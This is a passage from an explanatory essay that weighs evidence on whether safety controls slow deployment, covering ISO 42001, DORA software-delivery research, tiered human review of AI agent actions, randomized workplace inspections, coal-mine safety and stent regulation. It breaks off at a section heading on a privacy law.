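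A rising share of familiar inventions doesn't by itself prove that firms made fewer bold ones. Firms also chose whether to seek certification, and those that had already decided to concentrate on their existing products would have had more reason to seek it. Patents also miss many new ideas. *A Review of the Impact of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certifications* cites work by Guasch and colleagues, who count constraints on innovation among the costs of standards in general but conclude that the benefits outweigh the costs.

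Still, Benner and Tushman's results don't contradict the Indian experiment. A firm can get better at its existing work and worse at finding new work, and a study that covers only a few years will mostly show the improvement. The same AI governance process might speed up a company's tenth customer-service chatbot, because reviewers know what to ask, but slow its first agent that negotiates with suppliers. A count of systems in production would hide this, since ten similar chatbots add more to the count than a single new kind of agent does.

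### A management standard for AI

In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a counterpart to ISO 9001 for AI governance. Like ISO 9001, it sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work, not for how any particular product performs. A company that wants a certificate has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and correct problems as it finds them. An annex lists 38 controls, and outside auditors check whether the company meets the standard.

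Early holders of the certificate include Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Both sell AI to large organisations that can't easily inspect how it was built, and Terlaak and King would expect a signal to be most valuable in that situation. Both were already growing quickly before they had the certificate, so their later growth isn't evidence of its effect.

No study yet seems to have compared ISO/IEC 42001 adopters with similar companies that didn't adopt it. Such a study would be fairly easy to start because certificates are dated. To test for signalling, researchers could check separately whether adopters win more customers and whether they deploy more AI in their own operations. A company that wants only the signal has little reason to change how it deploys AI internally.

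### Where the comparison with factories breaks down

The factory evidence applies best to AI errors that are frequent and cost the deployer money. If a chatbot gives customers the wrong delivery date, they complain, and staff have to respond. A company can count such errors every week, find out what causes them and see whether a change helped, much as the mills did with stained cloth. Some companies probably log every AI conversation but don't analyse the logs, just as the mills kept defect records that nobody read.

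Rare failures are much harder to manage this way. If 5% of a mill's cloth is defective, an inspector who checks 100 pieces will find about five bad ones. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has a 90% chance of finding none of the dangerous answers. The company can't tell from such a review whether its safety work is effective, and an executive who sees a year of clean reports may decide to cut the safety budget.

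The other difference is that defective cloth usually costs its maker money, while an AI system that unfairly rejects job applicants may cost its deployer almost nothing, because the applicants may never learn that they were treated unfairly. The studies of ISO 9001 and the Indian mills measured what adopters gained, so they provide little evidence about safety work that mainly benefits other people.

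These studies also did not measure deployment speed. The mills increased the output of a product they already made, and the ISO studies recorded growth, profits and survival. Deploying an AI system is more like launching a new product. Software companies are a closer comparison, because they release new versions frequently and record how long each one takes.

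## Do careful software teams deliver more slowly?

Little more than a decade ago, releasing a new version of software could require meticulous planning, formal approvals and hundreds of error-prone manual steps, and some teams risked a release only once a year. Research that began in 2013 suggested that this caution was self-defeating, because reliability seemed to require smaller and far more frequent releases. The research programme, DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), joined Google Cloud in 2018. Google sells tools for building and releasing software, so it has some commercial interest in the findings.

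### What DORA measures

DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* draws on 78 interviews and a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. The survey covered three measures of speed, which DORA calls throughput, and two of instability.

| Measure | What it records | Answers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from committing code to running it in production | 24% under a day, 15% over a month |
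| Deployment frequency | How often the organisation releases code | 23% at least daily, 24% less than monthly |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to restore service after a bad release | 57% under a day, 15% over a week |
| Change fail rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair | 17% of respondents at or below 4%, 38% above 16% |
| Rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned fixes | 13% of respondents at or below 4%, 47% above 16% |

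Unlike the comparisons between well-governed and poorly governed companies, these questions are about elapsed time. But lead time is measured only from when a developer commits a change to the team's shared code. If lawyers spend six months deciding whether a project may begin, lead time does not include those months.

### Do speed and stability go together?

DORA used an algorithm to sort respondents into seven groups by their answers about speed, instability, burnout, product quality and four other factors. Two of the groups, with about 20% of respondents each, were both fast and stable. Another 15% worked slowly but produced good, stable software, and 17% had stable systems but wasted much of their effort on inefficient processes. The remaining 28% had unstable software. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth". It also cites one group, 7% of the sample,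 as a warning against speed without stability, but describes that group as both slow and unstable.

The fast and stable teams show that a team can be both, but not that a team can speed up without losing stability. Suppose 2% of a strong team's releases fail if it releases weekly and 5% if it releases daily, while 10% of a weak team's releases fail if it releases monthly and 20% if it releases weekly. If the strong team releases daily and the weak team monthly, the faster team will look more reliable in a survey, even though releasing more often raises each team's failure rate. Good management could produce this pattern, just as it could make AI governance and deployment rise together.

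DORA also grouped the teams after collecting their answers, partly by speed and stability. If the two were unrelated, about a quarter of teams would still beat the median on both. The actual share is 40%, so speed and stability probably do go together in this sample, but a group with a good average can still include teams that are fast and unreliable.

The answers are estimates, and a team with poor monitoring may report few failures because it doesn't notice them. Most respondents were volunteers whom DORA recruited through blog posts, emails and social media. It used a separate panel to reach industries and people underrepresented among the volunteers. People who follow a research programme known for promoting fast releases are more likely than most to work in teams that release quickly, and they also know which answers look good. DORA acknowledges some of these limits. In 2025 it began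 calling its results comparisons instead of "effects", and it says the best comparison is between the same application at different times.

### Approval by an outside board

Many companies require a change advisory board, made up of people outside the team, to approve software changes before release. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that this kind of approval was associated with slower delivery in DORA's 2019 research, which found no evidence of fewer failed changes. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim had reached the same conclusion in their 2018 book *Accelerate*.

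If a board meets once a week, a change that is ready at a random moment waits three and a half days on average, even if the discussion takes five minutes. Board members who are far from the work may also fail to understand what a change will do. Teams respond to the delay by saving up changes and releasing them together, which DORA found was riskier.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, also doubted that the boards work. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* includes the regulator's finding that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that in some firms the board rejected nothing in 2019. According to the software company Kosli, most financial firms rated their own change management as mature, even though failures of change management were the most common cause of the incidents they reported to the regulator. These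 self-ratings were no more reassuring than those in surveys of AI governance.

Teams that expect scrutiny may drop their weakest changes before the board sees them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless. DORA's finding about failures could also reflect reverse causality, since DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after stability problems. Boards would then be most common where failures had been most common. If a board cut its team's failure rate from 20% to 10%, the team would look no better than one that had always been at 10% without a board.

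The evidence that approval boards slow delivery is stronger than the evidence that they catch no problems. Some of the delay may come from confusion about the process rather than from the review itself, since DORA found that teams performed better when they clearly understood how to get a change approved.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, which still prevents anyone from approving their own work. Automated tests should run at the same time, and the team should flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. The board can then focus on coordination and on decisions that weigh time to market against business risk.

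### Automated tests and small releases

Automated testing is also a control, but it doesn't require waiting for a meeting. Under continuous integration, developers frequently merge their work into the shared code, and a server builds and tests the software each time. Several studies have followed projects before and after they adopted this practice.

*The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) found that projects delivered 3.43 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per release after adopting a service such as Travis CI. Release frequency did not change significantly, so total output rose by roughly the same factor. In a survey, 77% of participants said that continuous integration got accepted changes to users faster.

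Comparing a project with its own past rules out fixed differences between projects, such as what the software is for, but growth could still explain the result. A project that is attracting more contributors will produce more changes anyway, and has more reason to automate its tests. The releases also became larger, whereas DORA advises making them smaller.

Studies disagree on whether continuous integration shortens the time it takes to accept a change. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (2021), a review of the research, describes a study of 103,284 pull requests from 40 projects in which it did. A study of 87 projects found that continuous integration could lengthen that time. In a third study, of 77 projects, acceptance had been getting slower as the projects matured, and it kept slowing at about the same rate after they adopted continuous integration. Automated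 tests therefore don't reliably make each change faster. But in the 77 projects, checking every change automatically added no visible delay, unlike the approval boards DORA studied.

The evidence for small releases needs care because of how researchers count failures. The Financial Conduct Authority found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had a higher share of successful changes, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. Some of that is arithmetic. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a week, each with a 2% chance of a serious fault. If it releases them separately, 2% of its releases fail. If it releases them together, the release fails whenever at least one change is faulty, and the probability of that is

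$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

A team that releases twenty changes separately appears about 17 times as reliable as one that releases them together, although its code has just as many faults. Separate releases do make repairs faster, because the team knows which change caused a failure and can undo it without undoing the other nineteen.

Counting incidents instead of failure rates avoids this problem. Within a year, Australia's Commonwealth Bank doubled the number of changes it put into production while having fewer and shorter incidents, according to iTnews' *CBA pushing to production more often, with fewer incidents*. The bank credits a shared engineering platform and security checks built into development. Because the bank is describing its own success and changed several things at once, this is weak evidence about any single control, but it is still a useful counterexample to the idea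 that more releases must mean more incidents.

### When AI writes the code

The spread of AI coding tools is a test of what happens when teams write code faster but their controls don't keep pace. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. By 2025, 90% of respondents to DORA's survey used AI at work, and those who relied on it more reported higher throughput but still reported higher instability.

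DORA calculated the results differently in the two years, which may explain some of the reversal in throughput. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the 2025 figures showed "not a huge improvement" but "decidedly an improvement". DORA ran the 2025 survey in the middle of the year, when AI agents could do much less of a programmer's work than they can now.

A fast team might be able to tolerate more failures if it also fixes them faster. DORA tested this by checking whether instability did less damage where people used more AI, and found no sign that it did. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

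DORA attributes this to controls that have fallen behind. AI tends to produce larger batches of code, which are harder to review. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes code that "piles up in front of manual security reviews", and warns that the volume can overwhelm reviewers and release systems. It calls the cost of extra failures the "instability tax", which comes from going faster rather than from safety.

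An example with invented inputs shows how the tax works. In it, AI raises a company's releases from 50 to 56 a year and its failure rate from 5% to 6%. Expected failures then rise 34%, from 2.5 to about 3.4 a year, while releases rise only 12%. If each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour, the extra failures cost about $344,000 a year. That's about a third of the nearly $1 million that six extra features are expected to earn in DORA's example.

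DORA calls the rise in instability temporary, but it appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 surveys. Newer usage data show more improvement in testing than in speed. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from the newsletter of the testing company CircleCI, analyses more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Tests on teams' main code were passing more often, after a five-year low, and developers were fixing breakages sooner, but most teams still weren't delivering much faster. Activity on changes not yet merged into the main code had grown by 40% since the first quarter, and review had not become correspondingly easier. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar pressure on reviewers in a study by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Code that passes its tests can still cause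 problems after release, so these findings don't show that the instability has gone away.

DORA's 2025 survey also comes close to testing directly for complements. It examined whether 15 practices changed AI's effect on outcomes, the same kind of interaction as in the payoff table, and found substantial evidence that seven did. For example, working in small batches was associated with a stronger link between AI use and product performance, and frequent use of the "undo" feature in version control was associated with a stronger link between AI use and team performance.

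One of the seven, a "clear and communicated AI stance", resembles AI governance. Where developers knew which AI tools their employer allowed and whether its policy applied to them, AI use was more strongly linked to individual effectiveness and, less certainly, to throughput. But the score also rises when an employer expects people to use AI and supports experiments with it, so it partly measures enthusiasm. Hidden differences between teams could also produce these stronger links. Still, this is better evidence that governance can complement AI than a comparison of self-rated maturity, because it tests whether AI brings larger gains where the rules are clear.

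### Reviewing what AI agents do

AI agents can act faster than any team can release software, so the same choice is harder for a company that reviews their actions. The tiered scheme from Schellman's survey resembles DORA's advice. Low-risk actions run with only a log, a person checks medium-risk actions within 24 hours, and high-risk actions wait for approval.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 70% are low-risk, 25% medium-risk and 5% high-risk, and each review takes three minutes.

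| Rule | Review before the action | Review afterwards | Total staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 50 hours | None | 50 hours |
| Tiered review | 2.5 hours | 12.5 hours | 15 hours |

Tiers cut total review time by 70% and the time that can hold up the agent by 95%. One person could handle the approvals in a morning, and a second could do the later checks over a day and a half. If one reviewer working eight hours a day has to approve everything, the backlog grows by 840 actions a day. After a week, it would take that reviewer more than five working weeks to clear.

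To keep up, the reviewer could spend only 29 seconds on each action. State of AI warns that approvals under such a rule become rubber stamps "within a quarter or two". It gives no data for that, but the claim is plausible at 29 seconds per action.

Whether tiers are less safe depends on how well a company sorts the actions and how carefully it would otherwise review them. Suppose ten of the 1,000 actions would do harm, with eight in the high-risk tier, one in the medium and one in the low. If a three-minute review catches 90% of harmful actions, requiring approval for every action would stop nine of them. Tiered review would stop about seven and usually discover another afterwards. The company would therefore spend 35 extra hours a day to stop about two more harmful actions, which could be worthwhile if the agent moves money but probably isn't if it books meeting rooms. But if a hurried 29-second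 review catches only 30%, requiring approval for every action would stop just three, making it slower and less safe than tiered review.

Sorting the actions into tiers can be difficult. State of AI lists "customer communications" as medium-risk but "external communications" as high-risk, so an email to a customer could belong in either tier. If the agent sends 200 such emails a day, moving them into the high-risk tier raises the daily approval time from 2.5 hours to 12.5. The scheme also divides some tiers further. For example, an agent might update documentation under delayed review but need approval before changing how a program encrypts data.

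Many companies haven't made these decisions. Among organizations with agents in testing or production, 38% said they reviewed only high-risk or high-impact decisions, and 22% had set thresholds that trigger a review. Schellman reports that more advanced companies have converged on tiers, but its gap of 78% against 22% is between companies at different levels of maturity, so it can't show that tiers speed up deployment.

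The comparison with software is also limited because a team can usually undo a bad release, while some of an agent's actions are irreversible. Tiered review relies on being able to undo mistakes, which is why the scheme calls for rollback as well as logs. An agent can harm someone through a series of actions that each look low-risk. A check within 24 hours is soon enough to fix a wrong entry in a backed-up database, but too late if the agent has emailed a patient's records to a stranger.

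## What happens when safety is imposed from outside?

Nearly every firm compared so far chose how careful to be, so good management could explain why careful firms also do better. The Indian textile mills are the main exception. If a lottery decides which firms must be careful, well-run firms are no more likely than badly run ones to end up in the careful group. A law can do nearly the same if the firms it covers don't differ from the rest in other ways that matter.

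### What a lottery fixes

In the earlier example of 1,000 invented firms, half are well managed. Half of the well-managed firms deploy AI agents, compared with a tenth of the rest. Governance has no effect on deployment, although firms that have it are twice as likely to deploy agents. If a regulator picked 500 of the firms at random and made them adopt mature governance, about 250 of them would be well managed. About 125 of those would deploy agents, as would about 25 of the other 250, so the deployment rate would be about 30%. The 500 firms not picked would have about the same mix of management, so their rate would also be about 30%. Comparing the two groups would correctly show no effect, without anyone having to measure management quality.

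In practice, some firms ignore an order and others adopt governance without one. Suppose that 75% of the firms drawn end up with governance, compared with 35% of the rest, and that 34% of the first group deploy agents, compared with 30% of the second. The draw then changed governance at 40 firms in every 100 and deployment at 4, so the effect on a firm whose governance it changed is

$$\frac{34 - 30}{75 - 35} = 0.10$$

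or ten percentage points. Economists call the draw an instrument. The method works only if the draw affects deployment through governance and in no other way, which the data can't prove. If the regulator's letter also frightened some firms into dropping AI projects, the method would wrongly count that as an effect of governance. Dividing also magnifies errors. One percentage point of outside influence on deployment would shift the answer by 2.5 points.

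### Random safety inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones the regulator hadn't chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The decline in injuries seemed to last at least five years.

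The team counted workers' compensation claims rather than the injuries in the logs that firms keep for inspectors. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and tell firms to fill them in, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries while reducing the number that actually occur. When the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled. A company that starts to monitor its AI properly may likewise record more failures even if fewer occur. This is one possible explanation for Sinch's finding that firms with mature guardrails reported more rollbacks.

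The effects on the business were small, but the study measured some of them much more precisely than others.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

"No detectable job loss" is a strong result, because a fall in employment of more than about half a percent would be surprising given these figures. The result for sales is much weaker. A firm with sales of $4 million could have lost over $300,000 in sales a year without the study detecting it, while the average direct saving on injury claims was about $6,600 a year. Levine estimates that employers and their insurers saved $98,000 to $197,000 in total over five years, by adding $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for every dollar of claims. That multiplier comes from an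 insurer's survey of executives. The study is good evidence that inspections prevent injuries without reducing employment, but it does not show whether the inspected firms gained or lost money overall.

The comparison was also not fully random, because the researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator drew names. They chose their own comparison firms, matched on industry, region and number of employees. For this reason, the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate" in a review. The department also noted that inspectors had some discretion to skip firms on their list, so the comparison group may include a few that the lottery had picked. Injuries and business results had followed similar paths in the two groups before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible.

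A larger federal lottery, which had a proper comparison group, covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the research, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. If inspections did nothing, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The study again found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

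The lottery only partly determined which workplaces were inspected. Inspectors visited about 80% of the workplaces it chose, but also 24% of the others within the next three years. Dividing 3% by the difference of 56 percentage points gives roughly 5.4% fewer serious injuries per inspection. This figure is approximate because the two groups were inspected at different times. The published study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 9% of serious injuries over five years, close to the California figure. It also finds that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. As with tiered review of AI agents, the benefit depended on where the checking happened as well as how much was done.

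Inspections enforce existing rules. Neither study measures what firms spend to comply with rules they would follow anyway, or how many accidents the threat of an inspection prevents.

Levine also explained to Congress why voluntary schemes are hard to judge. The federal regulator's Voluntary Protection Programs recognise workplaces with good safety records. Members have far fewer injuries than their industry average, but a workplace needs a below-average injury rate to join or stay in. Comparing members' injury rates over time would also mislead. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join, so the members will seem to have improved. A scheme that certified AI companies only after a year without incidents would look effective for the same reason.

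### Can regulation pay for itself?

In 1991 Michael Porter, a Harvard scholar of business strategy, argued that strict environmental rules can make firms more productive by pushing them to find improvements they had overlooked. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. In later work with Claas van der Linde, Porter applied it specifically to well-designed rules. If something similar holds for AI, a law that made companies list and monitor their AI systems might lead them to deploy more AI.

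Critics object that a firm shouldn't need a law to make it collect profits already within reach, and that compliance takes workers and equipment away from production. The economist Wayne Gray estimated that safety regulation accounted for as much as 30% of the slowdown in American manufacturing productivity growth in the 1970s. Still, firms can leave large profits uncollected, as the Indian mill owners did for years because they didn't believe that measuring defects would pay.

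Brynjolfsson and colleagues appeal to Porter's idea in their study of predictive analytics in American factories. In their survey, about 25% of plants said that government regulations or agencies chose at least some of the data they collect. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency requires some paper mills, refineries and chemical plants to monitor their emissions continuously. A plant that has already paid for sensors and trained people to report the readings may need to spend little more to start using them for forecasting. The study therefore uses government-mandated data collection as an instrumental variable for the use of predictive analytics.

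The survey scored each plant's use of predictive analytics from 0 (never) to 4 (daily), and the average was 1.12. Plants with a mandate scored 0.32 higher than those without one, after allowing for industry, size, management practices and other characteristics. In an ordinary comparison of plants, each additional point was associated with about 0.9% more sales from the same inputs, worth $285,000 a year to the average plant. Using the mandate as an instrument for analytics use raised the estimated gain to about 5%, or $1.6 million, with a margin of error from 2% to 8%.

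Plants with a mandate sold about 1.6% more from the same inputs (0.32 × 5.1%). The instrumented estimate is right only if all of that 1.6% came from predictive analytics. If 1.35 percentage points of it came from something else, the estimate would fall to 0.9%, the same as the ordinary estimate.

The study itself gives an example of another possible source of productivity gains. When Paul O'Neill took over the aluminium company Alcoa in the late 1980s, he made safety the priority. The effort to prevent accidents produced data on how well the equipment worked and who maintained it. Alcoa turned the data into new performance measures, reviewed them more often and tied managers' pay to them, and productivity rose along with safety. The story shows how safety work might pay for itself, but none of those steps requires predictive analytics. If government mandates work as O'Neill's did, they raise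 productivity in several ways, and using the mandates as an instrument attributes the combined gain to predictive analytics alone.

Plants with mandates may also differ from other plants in their industry for reasons unrelated to the mandate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue in slides for a 2021 conference that inspections and reporting are close to random in many places, and cite the California study. But California's lottery decided which firms were inspected, not which plants must report their emissions. Plants also self-report whether they have a mandate, and a manager who knows which data the regulator requires may be more likely to run a plant that uses data well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in the slides that the evidence comes largely from comparing different plants, not the same plant before and after a mandate.

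Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two explanations for the jump from 0.9% to 5%. First, the survey may measure the use of analytics imprecisely, which would shrink the ordinary estimate. This could explain the whole jump only if less than a fifth of the recorded differences between otherwise similar plants were real, which seems too little for a carefully tested question. Second, the plants that responded to the mandate may have had more to gain than most. This is plausible and close to what Porter had in mind, but it would mean the 5% doesn't apply to a typical plant.

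A separate test supports the claim that analytics raises productivity. Plants that adopted it between 2010 and 2015 were no more productive than non-users until 2013, then became more productive, and by 2016 matched plants that had used it since at least 2010. That timing is hard to explain by reverse causality. But this test does not use the mandate, so it is not evidence about the effects of regulation.

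The 0.32 may be more relevant to AI governance than the 5%. Plants that regulators required to collect data also made more use of a technology that depends on data. Rules that require good records could prepare a company for AI in the same way, though the same doubts about how these plants differ from others apply.

### Rules that cost output

The best-known evidence against the Porter hypothesis comes from the US Clean Air Act. Each year the government lists the counties whose air fails a national standard for a pollutant, and plants there that emit that pollutant face stricter rules. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) used nearly 1.2 million yearly records of factories from 1972 to 1993. Among polluting plants that stayed open, stricter rules were associated with a 2.6% fall in productivity, meaning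 they produced less from the same labour, capital and materials.

A chimney filter counts as capital and a compliance officer as labour, but neither produces anything the factory can sell.

Counties don't fail the standard at random. A county may fail because its factories are busy, and busy factories may be unusually productive. Greenstone and colleagues therefore compared polluting plants with cleaner plants in the same county and with plants in the same industry elsewhere. They also followed plants as their county's status changed. A local boom that affected all plants equally can't explain the result, but one that affected only the polluters could. Some of the "clean" plants probably faced stricter rules too, which would make the measured cost too small.

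Like most such studies, this one measures output by sales, which hides part of the cost because a plant that makes less but charges more can seem just as productive. Greenstone and colleagues could check this for ready-mixed concrete, because the census records how much each plant makes. Under the stricter rules, productivity measured by sales fell by only 0.6%. Prices had risen by 2.7%, and the amount of concrete made from the same inputs had fallen by an estimated 3.3%, though that last figure could be due to chance. After correcting for prices across manufacturing, and for plants that closed, they put the total loss of productivity at 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year, without subtracting the value of cleaner air.

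The same problem affects the study of mandated data, which also measured output by sales. If closely regulated plants charge more, or if the plants that couldn't afford to comply have closed, the survivors will look more productive than they are. Either effect could account for part of the 1.6%.

The effect on productivity varied widely between industries, from a fall of about 17% at makers of organic chemicals to a rise of 2.5% at pulp and paper mills. The mills are the sort of exception Porter would expect. Porter's defenders could also object that the Clean Air Act usually required plants to install particular equipment, whereas a well-designed rule would have limited emissions and let each plant find the cheapest way to comply. That is a fair criticism of the law, but the hypothesis can be tested only if someone says in advance which rules are well designed. Otherwise, every costly rule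 could be called badly designed afterwards, and no evidence could count against the hypothesis.

Safety has a similar cost in coal mines. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) point out that well-managed mines may be both safer and more productive, which would hide any cost of safety. To avoid this problem, they studied American mines after a disaster (an accident with at least five deaths) at another mine in the same state. A mine's managers have no influence over when a disaster happens elsewhere, but the public anger that follows makes any further accident more costly for every mine nearby.

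In the second year after a disaster, the other mines in the state produced 11% less coal per hour of work. Their rate of fatal accidents fell by 80%, and their rate of less severe accidents fell by 18%. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41%. Gowrisankaran and colleagues then put a price on both sides of the exchange:

| Per hour of work | Value |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths, at $6.5 million per life | $1.69 |
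| Fewer less severe accidents, at $30,000 each | $0.24 |
| **Total gain in safety** | **$1.93** |
| **Extra labour needed to replace the lost coal** | **$4.84** |

The lost output was worth 2.5 times as much as the safety gains. The two would be equal only if a life were worth nearly $18 million, about twice the top of the range that Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite. This is a stronger claim than saying safety was a tax on the mines, because the $1.93 also includes the benefit to the miners.

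The study also measures the return on adding more caution to mines that were already heavily regulated. Death rates in American coal mines had fallen to about 4% of their 1900 level, so the added caution is more like a fiftieth safety test than a first. The study doesn't suggest that the earlier improvements weren't worthwhile.

Disasters of this size are rare, so the estimates depend on few events, and miners may work more slowly after one for reasons other than safety. Regulators don't seem to have caused the change, since Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no increase in inspections at the other mines in the state. When a miner died at a mine, inspections there increased, but neither productivity nor the rate of severe accidents changed significantly. Mine owners apparently reacted more to what the next accident might cost them than to extra inspections.

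Heavier fines had a milder effect of the same kind. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) examines a 2006 law that allowed penalties of up to $220,000 for a "flagrant" violation. After a mine received such a penalty, injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%, a loss worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. But mines incur these penalties through their own violations, perhaps often during a bad spell, and Levine notes that injury rates usually fall back after a spike whether or not an inspector comes. The penalties may therefore have prevented fewer injuries than these figures suggest, which would make each prevented injury more expensive.

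These results contradict the inspection lottery less than they appear to. The California study could easily have missed a 6% fall in sales. Its firms were also small, with 34 employees on average, and some probably had hazards that were cheap to fix.

Safety and output can also rise together under outside pressure. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite Catherine Hausman's study of American nuclear power plants, which became both safer and more efficient after states opened their electricity markets to competition. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing, so its owner may have had a strong financial reason to prevent faults. Owners of some AI systems also lose money when those systems fail, as a bank does with its fraud detector, but other systems' mistakes mainly hurt people other than the owner.

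### Tests that delay products and inform buyers

Studies of factories and mines measure output, while data on medical devices directly measure how long new products take to reach users. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, in Europe and the United States from 2004 to 2013. Regulators in both places required manufacturers to show that a stent was safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also required evidence that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial.

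| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents a doctor could choose from, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Share of stents with a published trial | 20% (stents sold only in the EU) | 85% |
| Average number of patients in a published trial | 280 (stents sold only in the EU) | 1,313 |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States ten months later than in Europe, and 81% of the stents on sale in Europe never reached the United States. Those made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used, so counting products overstates how much choice American patients lost. Counting AI systems in production can mislead in the same way if most of the systems have few users.

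The trials also helped doctors choose between stents. European doctors could already use many stents while trials were still delaying their American launch, so Grennan and Town could observe how demand changed as results came out. Use of those stents became steadier and grew on average, while stents that weren't in American trials showed neither pattern. Doctors had been about equally uncertain about the two groups when they first went on sale in Europe, so the trial results probably caused the difference.

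Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to find the amount of testing that would be best for patients and manufacturers together. More testing lowers the risk of a poor stent, but it also delays good ones and raises the cost of entering the market, so beyond some point it does more harm than good. The best trials would have run at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU required. More testing would have raised the value of the European market by 3% to 7%, while the American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. The best length is shorter when trials are more expensive and longer when existing products are good, presumably because patients then lose less by waiting for new ones.

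Europe also benefited from tests that it didn't require. If the United States had required no more evidence than Europe did, the European market would have been worth 6.4% less, according to the model. One country's rules for testing AI could help buyers elsewhere in the same way, and could tempt other governments to leave the testing to someone else.

The study can't show what would happen without safety rules, because both markets had them. Its estimate of the best policy also assumes that trials of the untested stents would have taught doctors as much as trials of the tested ones did. Grennan and Town themselves, writing for LSE, advise care in drawing wider conclusions from stents. Heart specialists follow new devices closely, while many buyers of AI wouldn't know how to interpret a test report. A stent also stays the same after its trial, but an AI supplier may replace the model behind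 a product a few months after launch.

That last difference makes monitoring after launch more important for AI. Doctors in Europe learned almost nothing from ordinary use of the stents because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had and how the patient fared. Grennan and Town estimate that in the best case, where doctors could learn as much from such records as from a trial at no extra cost, the market would be worth 15% to 18% more because regulators could let products in sooner. Logging the use of an AI system is far cheaper than following a hospital's patients, so AI may come closer to that best case, at least where a company can see the harm and undo it.

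### What managers say about AI rules

Researchers have also used random assignment to study AI regulation, but what they measured was managers' plans. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States. Some, chosen at random, read about one of four kinds of regulation:

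- a general AI law, like the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large firms assess their own AI systems
- rules from the agency that oversees the manager's industry, such as the FDA for healthcare
- existing law that already applies to AI, such as negligence and civil rights law
- a data privacy law, like California's

All four reduced the number of business processes in which managers intended to use AI over the next year, according to the research team's summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* The survey average was about 3.4 processes. All four also led managers to give AI safety more importance. This tradeoff between adoption and ethical concern was sharper at smaller firms and didn't appear in the car and transport industries. An earlier version of the study, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*,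 reports that rules specific to an industry or agency discouraged managers less than general ones.

The managers also divided up an imaginary AI budget. Those who read about a general law, agency rules or existing law gave two to three percentage points more to developing an AI strategy, on top of an average of about 15%. They took the money mainly from training employees and buying AI software. Managers who had read about regulation also planned to hire more managers, much as the coal industry did after a disaster. If they acted on these plans, regulation would shift effort from using AI to planning it, and less employee training might make the AI they did use less safe.

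Random assignment makes it clear that the reading changed the answers, but not that a law would change behaviour in the same way. The group that read about existing law planned to adopt less AI even though its legal position hadn't changed. Some of the effect probably came from a reminder that AI can lead to lawsuits, which managers might forget before they next set a budget. A real law would also bind competitors, and it might come with guidance that reduced the uncertainty.

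The evidence on safety is even weaker. Managers rated safety as more important, but they didn't have to spend anything to say so. None of the six spending categories was specifically for safety work, though the strategy budget could cover ethical questions. The answers are also old. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) circulated the first results three years before ChatGPT appeared, and managers who now use AI every day may be harder to deter from using it.

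### What developers did about a privacy law

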